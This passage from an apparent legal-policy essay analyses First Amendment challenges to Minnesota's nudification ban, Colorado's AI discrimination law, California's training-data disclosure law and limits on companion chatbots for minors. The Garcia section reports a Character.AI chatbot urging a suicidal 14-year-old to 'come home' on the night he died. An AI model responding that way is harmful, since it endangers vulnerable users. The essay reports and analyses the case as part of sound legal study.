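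### When the harm happens

xAI argues that the state already has narrower tools, namely its own deepfake law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Minnesota says those laws work only after the damage. Someone has to find the image, identify the person responsible, which many victims can't do, and reach him through a court.

The women who testified knew the man who had made the fake images of them. Their case shows a different gap in the law. One of them, Molly Kelley, told FOX 9 in *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* that the harm is "at creation" and that the sharing laws do not address it. But a use rule against making such images would have applied to him without regulating any company. The state's better reason for regulating the tool is how quickly it works. Kelley told lawmakers that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and have a fake before the next lesson, and school reports in the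 legislative record describe boys passing such pictures around in lunchrooms. Judge Kaplan gave a similar reason in *Corley* for stopping DeCSS before anyone used it.

The evidence gives less direct support to Minnesota's claim that the injury is complete when the tool makes the picture. Kelley stopped going to work, and another witness, Megan Hurley, missed two months and went into debt. They suffered these losses after learning of the images, and partly because they could not know where the images had gone. The losses are strong evidence for preventing fakes, but they do not show that an undiscovered picture injures anyone.

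The distinction between creating and sharing images matters because accounts of what xAI conceded differ. Fortune reported a concession about distribution, and the state's own filing acknowledges that xAI sees different interests at stake in creation and sharing. But in the September ruling, as quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the trial judge wrote that xAI does not dispute the state's interest "in curbing the generation of those images." If later judges repeat that reading, xAI will lose a contested point that it may never have given up.

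The state's claim that existing laws have failed was also premature. According to the Congressional Research Service, platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up the federal takedown process. Minnesota's governor signed H.F. 1606 on May 7, before anyone could have measured what that process would achieve. Waiting longer would still not address Kelley's concern, since a picture that nobody posts never triggers a takedown.

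### Liability without knowledge

The act does not require the state to show that a company intended an image, knew about it or was careless. xAI says that it forbids nudification, blocks it and sues people who get around the blocks, yet remains liable whenever someone succeeds. Minnesota's lawyers did not deny this and defended the rule as written.

Lawyers take the objection seriously because of two Supreme Court cases. The first, *Smith v. California* (1959), struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookstore, even if the bookseller didn't know what was in it. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but the Court reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for every book will stock only those he has inspected, so customers will lose access to lawful books too. The Court called this "a censorship affecting the whole public." It did not say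 how much a state must prove the bookseller knew.

In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Court held that a state must prove recklessness to punish someone for making threats. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, and Colorado convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Court set the conviction aside because the state had not had to prove that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his words would be taken as threats. True threats are also unprotected, but the requirement is meant to keep people from abandoning lawful speech that is close to a threat.

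Minnesota's act could still violate the First Amendment even though many of the images it covers are unprotected. Even *New York v. Ferber*, the 1982 case that the state cites for its power to ban child sexual abuse material, required some element of knowledge for criminal liability over such material.

Minnesota can distinguish these cases in several ways. One is that its law is civil, but that helps only a little. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court noted that fear of damages can silence people more effectively than fear of prosecution. The jury award there was $500,000, the same sum that Minnesota can now seek for a single use. Still, civil liability sometimes requires less than recklessness. The Court has let states make publishers pay private individuals for careless falsehoods, though not for blameless ones when the subject is of public concern.

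A more promising answer is that Grok Imagine is a product. The justices said in *Smith* that a state may hold a food seller strictly liable, because no constitutional freedom depends on the supply of food. Representative Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author, called nudification tools "a defective product that shouldn't exist," and the state cites a Florida ruling that let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot company. But product liability is often not fully strict. In many states, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must show that a safer one was reasonably available, and H.F. 1606 does not require this.

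The bookseller comparison is also imperfect. Smith could not read every book, but an image company can screen every picture with classification software before the user sees it. The lack of a consent exception makes screening easier, because the company can usually tell from the original and edited pictures alone whether a body part is newly visible. If the legislature added a consent exception and kept strict liability, the company would have to guess whether the person had consented.

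Classifiers still make mistakes, and the law penalizes only wrongly allowed edits. Suppose Minnesotans request a million edits a year, and a good filter wrongly allows one in 100,000. The company could owe as much as $5 million for those ten violations, although a judge could set a much lower figure. Wrongly refusing to edit 50,000 beach photographs would only annoy some customers.

Minnesota replies that xAI plainly knows how to identify and count illegal uses and "cannot play the proverbial ostrich." This conflates knowing that a tool is misused with knowing about a particular image. General knowledge of misuse would be good evidence of recklessness, if liability under the statute depended on that. A court could also uphold the act by reading "allow" to mean knowingly or recklessly tolerate, as when a landlord allows drug dealing in a building, but no court has yet adopted that reading.

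### What the figures show

In July, xAI said in a suit against one of its users that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. Minnesota cites rounded versions of these figures as proof of a flood of illegal content. The figures show that misuse is common in absolute terms and that xAI can detect a good deal of it. They don't show what share of Grok's output is unlawful, because xAI gave no total. Reports to the center concern children, so they are weak evidence about fake nudes of adults. The number of reports also depends on how hard a company looks for misuse.

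A second estimate, from testimony to the legislature, is that an image-editing feature xAI launched on X produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in its first 11 days, including 23,000 of children. These made up roughly 65 percent of the images created. But "sexualized" is a wider term than "nude," and the testimony doesn't include how many images showed real people or how many of those people had agreed. The estimate fits Minnesota's broad definition of "intimate part" better than a narrow one, but the broad definition also covers harmless swimwear pictures.

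The state told the court that about 95 percent of deepfakes are sexual and nonconsensual. If that figure comes from deepfakes that researchers found online, it leaves out images that consenting couples never post, so it is weaker evidence about all the deepfakes people make than about those that circulate.

xAI's own evidence is thinner. It pleaded that "many" of its users' images are constitutionally protected, and it supplied a handful of examples. The state is right to press the point, because under *Moody* the burden is xAI's, and only xAI holds the logs that could meet it.

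### Grok in Minnesota

xAI changed its product before the judge ruled. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company disabled nudification for users in the state, added controls based on location, and saw its moderation of Minnesotans' image-editing prompts rise by more than 10 percent. That last figure could support either side. The extra refusals may be fakes that Grok would previously have produced despite xAI's rules, or they may be shirtless men and swimsuits that the rules allowed. A sample of the refused prompts would show which, and it would be the most useful evidence that xAI could give the court.

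In April, a FOX 9 reporter used a free app to turn a Facebook photograph into a convincing fake in under a minute. In August, with the law in force, Grok refused the same photograph, but other easy-to-find sites still produced nudes. The test proves little about Grok, because it used one photograph and Grok already had a policy against such images. It does suggest that the law influences companies with lawyers and a reputation more than obscure websites. Minnesota says that laws against sharing such images fail because offenders are hard to find, but the operators of these sites are hard to find too.

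### Three refusals and a one-sentence order

The early rulings were mainly about the timing of the suit. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, and asked for emergency relief two days later. The trial judge, Donovan Frank, denied the request on July 31 in *Order* (2026) because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the act. He had asked both sides to agree on a truce until he could hold a hearing, but they could not. Companies challenging a state ban on prediction markets, due to take effect the same day as the nudification act, had sued early enough to get a decision in July.

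Frank heard the motion for a preliminary injunction on August 19 and denied it on September 4. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. He found that the public interest favored the state and that there was no irreparable harm, partly because a company that truly feared such harm would have sued sooner. The changes to Grok also counted against xAI, since it had shown little sign that fines or lost customers were imminent. That reasoning suits a claim about money better than one about speech, because if xAI's compliance keeps Minnesotans from making lawful pictures, the compliance itself is an injury.

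xAI appealed the same day and asked Frank to suspend the act during the appeal. He refused that as well, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. Then, on October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted the suspension in a single sentence. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) notes that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and described its protections against nudified images as rigorous.

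In February the same court had counted a 16-month delay against the legislator in *Kohls v. Ellison*. xAI waited only three months and sued before the act took effect, so the judges could have excused its delay without thinking much about the First Amendment. None of the four rulings decides whether the act violates the First Amendment.

The order's scope is also uncertain. News reports describe the act as on hold, but the motion that Frank described on July 31 asked him to bar enforcement only against xAI. If the appeals court's order is equally narrow, Minnesota can still enforce the act against every other nudification app.

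By early December, news outlets had reported no decision on the appeal itself. Frank could be the first to rule on the constitutional questions, when he decides the state's motion to dismiss the suit. MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026) reports that the state argues xAI cannot sue for its users and has no speech interest of its own. Frank wrote in September that the motion puts the constitutional claims "front and center."

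### Redrafting the act

The legislature could meet most of xAI's objections, though nearly every fix would leave some victims with less protection. Narrowing the definition of "intimate part" would probably resolve the most objections for the least lost protection. xAI's lawyers suggested borrowing from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose definition covers uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus and adult female nipples, as well as sexually explicit conduct. Minnesota's ban would then no longer cover images of shirtless men or people in swimsuits, and a student would have no claim under it if classmates made an image of her in a bikini or lingerie. The state could keep the broader definition for images of minors, but it would have to defend a ban on some pictures that are legal to take with a camera.

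Consent is harder to handle because a tool can't detect it. If ticking a box were enough, anyone could get around the ban by ticking it. A provider could instead require the depicted adult to prove who she is, for example by taking a live selfie that matches the uploaded photograph. The act would then resemble the age check that the Supreme Court upheld in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, since an adult could still get the picture after proving something about herself. But a violent partner can force someone to take a selfie, and the companies would hold a database of faces linked to nudes.

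Minnesota could address *Smith* and *Counterman* by amending the act to punish a company only if it knew of a substantial risk that its tool would make covered images and failed to take reasonable measures. xAI might still be liable under this test, given what it knew by early 2026. But victims, who now have to show little more than that the image came from the tool, would need the company's internal testing records. The state could make the company prove that its measures were reasonable, but in *Ashcroft* the justices were wary of making a defendant prove that his speech was lawful.

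Dunn proposed a safe harbor for platforms that act in good faith. Good faith alone is a weak condition, because a company can sincerely forbid something and still be bad at stopping it. Janine Kimble, the assistant attorney general, made roughly this point when she told the court that terms of service are not enough. The June draft of California's printer bill offers a better model, because it limited wrongful blocking as well as missed guns. In an image law, a limit on wrongful blocking would counter the incentive to refuse everything, but the state would have to admit openly that it tolerates some fake images of real people.

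An exception for satire, art and medicine would work best as a defense raised after the fact, since software can't determine whether an image contributes to public debate. Even then, it could hurt women in politics, whom people target with fakes because they are public figures. If the law listed fewer body parts, few satirists would need the exception.

xAI's other suggestion, to concentrate on distribution, would turn the act into a second sharing law. That would meet nearly all of its speech objections and give up the protection that Kelley and the others asked for.

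The legislature could also split the act in two, keeping the flat ban and large penalties for apps designed or marketed to undress people. It could identify those apps with purpose tests like the ones in the copy-protection law. A company's knowledge is rarely in doubt when its advertisement reads "Undress Any Girl You Want," a slogan that an anti-violence group quoted to lawmakers. The Supreme Court's decision in *Grokster* supports this half of the act because the file-sharing companies in that case faced liability for promoting illegal copying. Minnesota cites the case for a different point, the practical need to pursue a distributor instead of countless users.

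General-purpose tools would face only the duty to take reasonable measures. That would be easier to defend in court, but the looser rule would then cover Grok, the tool behind the 3 million estimate. The sites that still worked for FOX 9 in August would probably fall under the flat ban, though the attorney general would have to find out who runs them to enforce it.

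## Colorado's discrimination law and California's disclosure law

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring AI developers to take reasonable care that their systems not lead to discrimination, and California passed one requiring them to publish a summary of their training data. Neither law banned a model ability or punished people for misusing a tool. xAI sued over both laws. The court in Colorado has not ruled on free speech, because the state agreed not to enforce its law and then repealed it. In California, a federal judge refused to suspend the disclosure law, and xAI has appealed.

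### Reasonable care in Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about a person's job, education, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A developer had to "use reasonable care to protect consumers" from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as any use of AI that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age or disability. The law made an exception for using AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

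Developers also had to tell their customers about these risks and what they had done to reduce them, and post a summary online. If they learned that a system had probably discriminated, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Colorado's duty of care was closer to a capability rule than a use rule, because it fell on the developer and concerned the model's results. But it was less strict than Minnesota's nudification act, which can make a company liable for an image no matter how careful the company was. A developer that took sensible precautions would have complied with Colorado's duty even if an employer's use of its system led to discrimination.

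### Would the law have changed what Grok says?

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, describes the development of its chatbot Grok as a series of editorial choices. The company chooses which text to train on, which answers to reward and what to put in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question. Grok's prompt says that it should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. The complaint imagines a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, rather than Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player.

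The system prompt is useful evidence, because the justices in *Moody* gave weight to the fact that Facebook and YouTube write and apply their own standards. Other examples in the complaint are weaker. A blogger asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Grok answered "Drive" and the others answered "Walk," which xAI attributes to "some form of eco-bias." A simpler explanation is that the other models misunderstood the question. Many differences between chatbots may similarly be differences in skill, which would be hard to defend as editorial judgment.

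According to the complaint, any way of meeting the duty would have altered Grok. One published method for reducing bias supplements a training text containing "he worked as an engineer" with a version that uses "she." Others rewrite the system prompt or suppress parts of the model. But the duty covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses," so xAI could probably have reduced its exposure by contract. Its consumer terms already forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and housing, but its business terms do not expressly do so. Adding the ban to the business terms would have lost xAI some customers without changing Grok's answers.

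xAI also argues that users have a right to receive Grok's answers unaltered, whoever counts as the speaker. It cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad even though the foreign senders had no First Amendment rights. If courts accept this argument, they can protect a chatbot's answers without deciding whether the developer, the user or nobody is speaking.

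The diversity exception made the law much easier to attack because xAI could argue that the state penalized only the disparities it disliked. That would be viewpoint discrimination, which was one reason California's election deepfake law failed in court. Without the exception, Colorado could have said that it opposed discriminatory results of every kind. Even with it, Colorado might have replied that the exception concerns whom an employer or lender tries to reach, and that advertising a job more widely is not a viewpoint.

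xAI argues that Colorado had less restrictive options because the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and other laws already forbid intentional discrimination. But elsewhere in its complaint, xAI cites a pending disparate-impact suit over Workday's hiring software. Disparate impact means a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Existing law therefore goes further than xAI suggests. This makes it a better substitute for Colorado's law, but also weakens xAI's objection that the state overreached by regulating impact as well as intent.

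### Compelled speech and *303 Creative*

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not make children salute the flag. In 1977 it ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate.

xAI relies heavily on a more recent case from Colorado, *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith wanted to design wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings, and she feared that the state's anti-discrimination law would force her to. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that Colorado accepted that her work was expressive but argued that its interest in preventing discrimination justified the burden. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It held that the state could not make Smith create a message she rejected, even in the name of equal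 treatment.

The comparison with Grok is imperfect. Colorado conceded that Smith's websites were speech, but it has made no such concession about Grok's output. Smith would have designed each site herself, while nobody at xAI composes Grok's answers or sees most of them before the user does. And a wedding website celebrates the wedding, but few people would read a ranked list of job applicants as xAI's opinion about race or sex.

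If Colorado had to defend the duty, it could cite the 2006 case in which the Supreme Court made law schools accept military recruiters. The Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not regulate speech just because it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. By the same reasoning, a rule about who gets a job or a mortgage regulates a decision, and any change in what the software writes is a side effect.

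That argument works well when a score leads straight to a rejection. But SB 24-205 covered "any content" used as a basis for a decision, which xAI says would include interview questions and summaries of writing samples. These are closer to ordinary writing than a score is. The complaint also objects that the law would cover a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' schools and grades. That example is less troubling because such a list creates little foreseeable risk, so reasonable care would require little.

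### A truce and a repeal

The Justice Department (2026) announced on April 24 that it had intervened on xAI's side, saying that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results." Its complaint rested on the Equal Protection Clause, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, although the announcement sounds like a free speech argument. The department argued that the statute compels and authorizes discrimination by race, sex and religion. President Trump had criticized the Colorado law by name in a December 2025 executive order, which also created a task force to sue over state AI laws.

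On April 27, Colorado Attorney General Philip Weiser, whom xAI had sued, agreed not to enforce the law while lawmakers considered a replacement, according to Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026). He had called the law "really problematic" the previous August. The court then granted a joint motion to stay enforcement. HR Dive reports that xAI was to file an amended complaint or a motion for a preliminary injunction within 28 days of the state adopting new rules or legislation.

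On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new statute covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. The statute also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The provision behind xAI's main compelled speech claim therefore never took effect.

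xAI's suit probably had only a small part in this. Lawmakers had introduced a bill to repeal most of the law in August 2025, and a working group that Polis convened proposed dropping the duty on March 17, about three weeks before xAI sued. Polis had disliked the duty from the start because it regulated results regardless of intent.

In July, two months after the repeal, a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out the old statute, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in early October that xAI's suit was ongoing and that enforcement remained suspended. Weiser had scheduled an October 26 hearing on rules for the new law, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. With the duty of care gone, xAI's remaining speech objections would have to be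 mainly about what companies must disclose.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how much data they contain;
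- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or altered them;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

California's disclosure law covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security or aircraft operation, and defense systems available only to federal agencies. It sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

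xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. xAI has posted one as well, which names broad groups such as public internet data, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. These summaries make it harder to argue that compliance requires giving away secrets. xAI can still worry that the state will one day call such general answers inadequate.

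### The relaxed test for factual disclosures

Laws that dictate what someone must say normally face strict scrutiny. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised they would owe no legal fees if they lost. The state disciplined him partly for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts from customers.

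Under *Zauderer*, the government may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about a ban on advertising by electric utilities, set a stricter test for commercial speech. The government must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

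Companies that want to avoid *Zauderer* usually raise one of three objections. Some argue that the required statement isn't commercial speech. The narrowest definition covers only speech that proposes a transaction, which a summary of training data doesn't do. The Ninth Circuit has sometimes used a broader definition that includes information for actual or potential customers.

Others argue that *Zauderer* applies only to advertisements that would otherwise mislead people. The Supreme Court has not applied the relaxed test beyond that setting, but lower courts have used it to uphold required calorie counts in restaurants, country-of-origin labels on meat and warnings about cell phone radiation. Limiting the test to deception would endanger many ordinary consumer laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe that narrow reading as a minority position.

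The last objection is that the required facts are controversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made crisis pregnancy centers, which typically oppose abortion, post notices about services that included abortion. Ninth Circuit judges have since applied this objection to scientific disputes, refusing to use the relaxed test for warnings that acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate may cause cancer. Laws that require companies to describe the dangers of AI are open to the same objection, because experts disagree about many of those dangers.

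### The ruling of March 4

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He first considered whether AB 2013 regulates commercial speech. According to extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he found that it probably does, because the summaries help people choose among competing models. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for example, a customer might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data.

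xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to push developers away from data that California considers biased. It pointed to a legislative analysis that mentioned "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal replied that the phrase came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute mentions bias or tries to change what models say. He accepted that some customers might avoid a model because they thought its data was politically slanted, but said they were entitled to do so.

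Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial. He applied *Central Hudson* anyway, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But later evidence, he added, might show that they are of little use or that California asked for more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to win.

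That remark is less encouraging for xAI than it sounds, because Bernal was describing gaps in the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals." But the remark also exposes a weakness in the ruling. Under *Central Hudson* the government must justify its law, and the Supreme Court said in 2006 that burdens of proof at this early stage follow those at trial. If that applies here, missing evidence about whether the summaries work should count against California. xAI makes a version of this argument on appeal. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports its claims that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest the state had asserted and that Bernal speculated California might find a better one later.

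### The appeal

The ruling in the appeal, No. 26-1591, could affect disclosure laws well beyond AI. xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, California wants a standard close to rational-basis review, and a broad win for xAI would put nearly any disclosure law at risk. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports relaxed review for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The institute is a free speech organization at Columbia University, so not all free speech advocates side with xAI.

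xAI's argument about secrecy is more practical. It says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answers that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The answer is persuasive as long as the state accepts summaries like OpenAI's. But the twelve topics are a minimum, and the statute does not define "high-level." At oral argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

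As of November 28, the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his court. The appeals judges could uphold his order because xAI's evidence was thin, without saying much about *Zauderer*. That would leave other states without much guidance.

### When describing a model means changing it

A practical test is whether a developer can comply by telling the truth, without changing its model. xAI can comply with AB 2013 by stating that it trained Grok on public web pages, and the state cannot punish it under that law for having used them. Colorado's duty of care fails the test because a developer that found a serious risk of discrimination had to address it.

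Colorado's disclosure rules were harder to classify because they came with that duty. A developer that truthfully reported taking no steps against algorithmic discrimination might have satisfied the disclosure rules while giving the attorney general evidence that it had breached the duty of care. Developers would therefore have had a strong reason to change their models before describing them. A law that required the same report without the duty would put much less pressure on them to do so.

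The wording of the questions also matters. xAI objected that Colorado made it describe Grok using the state's contested definition of discrimination, when researchers disagree about how to measure bias. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit had a similar concern about a California law that made social media companies report on categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. Most of AB 2013 fits this advice, but it also requires developers to explain why they cleaned their data. A company would have to say if it removed racist text, and might face awkward questions if it left the text in.

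Customers may avoid Grok after reading what it was trained on, and xAI may then choose different data without any official ordering it to. Courts usually accept this kind of pressure because consumer disclosure is meant to inform buyers. The pressure is more suspect when officials can keep asking for detail until a developer gives up a practice they dislike, so a clear limit on what they may demand would help California defend its law.

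### Speech risks and practical limits

Disclosure rules usually burden less speech than capability rules or use rules. AB 2013 does not stop Grok from answering questions or punish anyone for sharing the answers. Mistakes in disclosure rules also do less harm. If California requires a useless disclosure, the developer wastes some time, but no user loses a lawful answer.

But a state defending a disclosure rule can't use the argument that won *Corley*, that the law targets a tool's function, because a duty to publish a statement plainly regulates speech. Its defense therefore depends heavily on getting a lenient test. If the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to AB 2013, the requirement to publish a modest summary of training data would face a harder test than the ban on DeCSS did.

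The practical benefits of California's law are also modest. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on her drawings. She may learn the source of a dataset and when the company collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. In the Colorado case, xAI suggested that the state could test models itself and publish the results, without compelling anyone to speak. Outside testing would work for a model's answers, but testers usually cannot see the training data or a company's internal findings.

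Disclosure also depends on someone acting on it. A statement about training data won't get a job for an applicant rejected by biased software, though it may help her lawyer prove a case under existing discrimination law. AB 2013 applies only to systems that Californians can use, so a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own staff doesn't have to publish anything under it. The law also doesn't require developers to disclose what a model can do. Newer statutes, such as California's SB 53, require developers of frontier models to publish risk assessments. These involve more judgment than a list of datasets, and requiring them is more open to the objections that xAI raised in Colorado.

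## Limits on what chatbots may do with children

Since 2025, a growing number of states have gone beyond requiring disclosures and limited what a chatbot may do or say when it talks to a minor. Most of these laws cover companion chatbots, AI programs that maintain something like a friendship or romance over many conversations. The laws resemble capability rules, but they restrict conversation itself, so it is hard for a state to argue, as Minnesota does about nudification tools, that it regulates only what a tool can do.

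### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on chatbots and free speech came from a private lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. On an app called Character.AI, he talked to a chatbot he had based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*, and came to treat it as a lover. The California Legislature's *AB 1064*, an analysis of a later bill, reprints some of their messages. When Setzer wrote that he was thinking of killing himself, the chatbot told him, in character, not to talk that way. One night in February 2024, he asked what it would say if he came home right then, and it urged him to. He died by suicide that night.

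His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google, which had licensed its technology. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The companies compared the chatbot to a character in a video game. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that they also relied on decades of rulings that protect media companies from suits over suicide and violence. In 1988, for instance, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a young man who had killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne. The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot was replying to a boy who had told it he wanted to die, whereas Osbourne's music was for a general audience.

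In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage," because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1119* (2026) reads that opinion as suggesting that protection weakens as an AI system acts with more autonomy.

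The title of Akin's summary overstates the ruling, since Conway postponed the question of whether chatbot output is speech. Even so, Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is speech, and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. His argument is stronger than hers on this point, because Setzer read English sentences and replied to them, and judges have protected computer code that far fewer people can read. Conway's position was also awkward, because she recognized a right to receive speech while doubting that the output was speech.

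The California committee argues for less protection on the grounds that a model produces text piece by piece and does not pass on a message that a human composed. It quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who compares AI to a toaster, which has no First Amendment rights. But Sunstein adds that restricting AI speech might violate the rights of human beings, so users could still have a claim under the view the committee cites.

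### The app as a product

Product liability law usually covers physical things and does not treat ideas or words as products. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Her examples of defects included missing age checks and the lack of a way to report problems.

Goldman thinks this distinction makes no sense. He argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can describe a defect without describing the app's output and behavior. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because "addictive" seemed to be another word for engaging. He also argued that a missing age check can't be a defect, because the government isn't allowed to require one. That argument became much weaker about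 five weeks after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and allowed Texas to require age checks for sexual material.

No appeals court will resolve the dispute in this case. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech group FIRE warned of profound implications for a widely used means of communication. But in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the agreement in principle also covered other families' suits. Conway's opinion remains one trial judge's ruling on a first motion, and it binds no other court.

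### Two California bills

In 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. AB 1064 would have barred a company from offering one to a child "unless the companion chatbot is not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. These included:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision;
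- having sexually explicit interactions with the child;
- putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

SB 243 regulates what the company does more than what the model can do. A company may not run a companion chatbot without a "protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content," which must include referring users to a crisis line. For users it knows to be minors, the company must disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit images. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. One bad answer does not necessarily violate SB 243, whereas a company would have violated AB 1064 if such an answer was merely foreseeable.

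Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He called the conduct AB 1064 addressed "abhorrent" but thought that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely and that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. His veto message didn't mention the First Amendment. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed industry pressure in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

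The industry trade association CCIA (2025) asked for the veto in a letter arguing that the bill's definitions were vague and its knowledge standards unreasonable. Its coalition pointed out that weight-loss tips can help one teenager and harm another who has an eating disorder, and that the chatbot has no information about the disorder unless the teenager mentions it. It also raised the case of a seven-year-old who asks about Santa Claus, where a chatbot that plays along would put the child's belief ahead of the facts.

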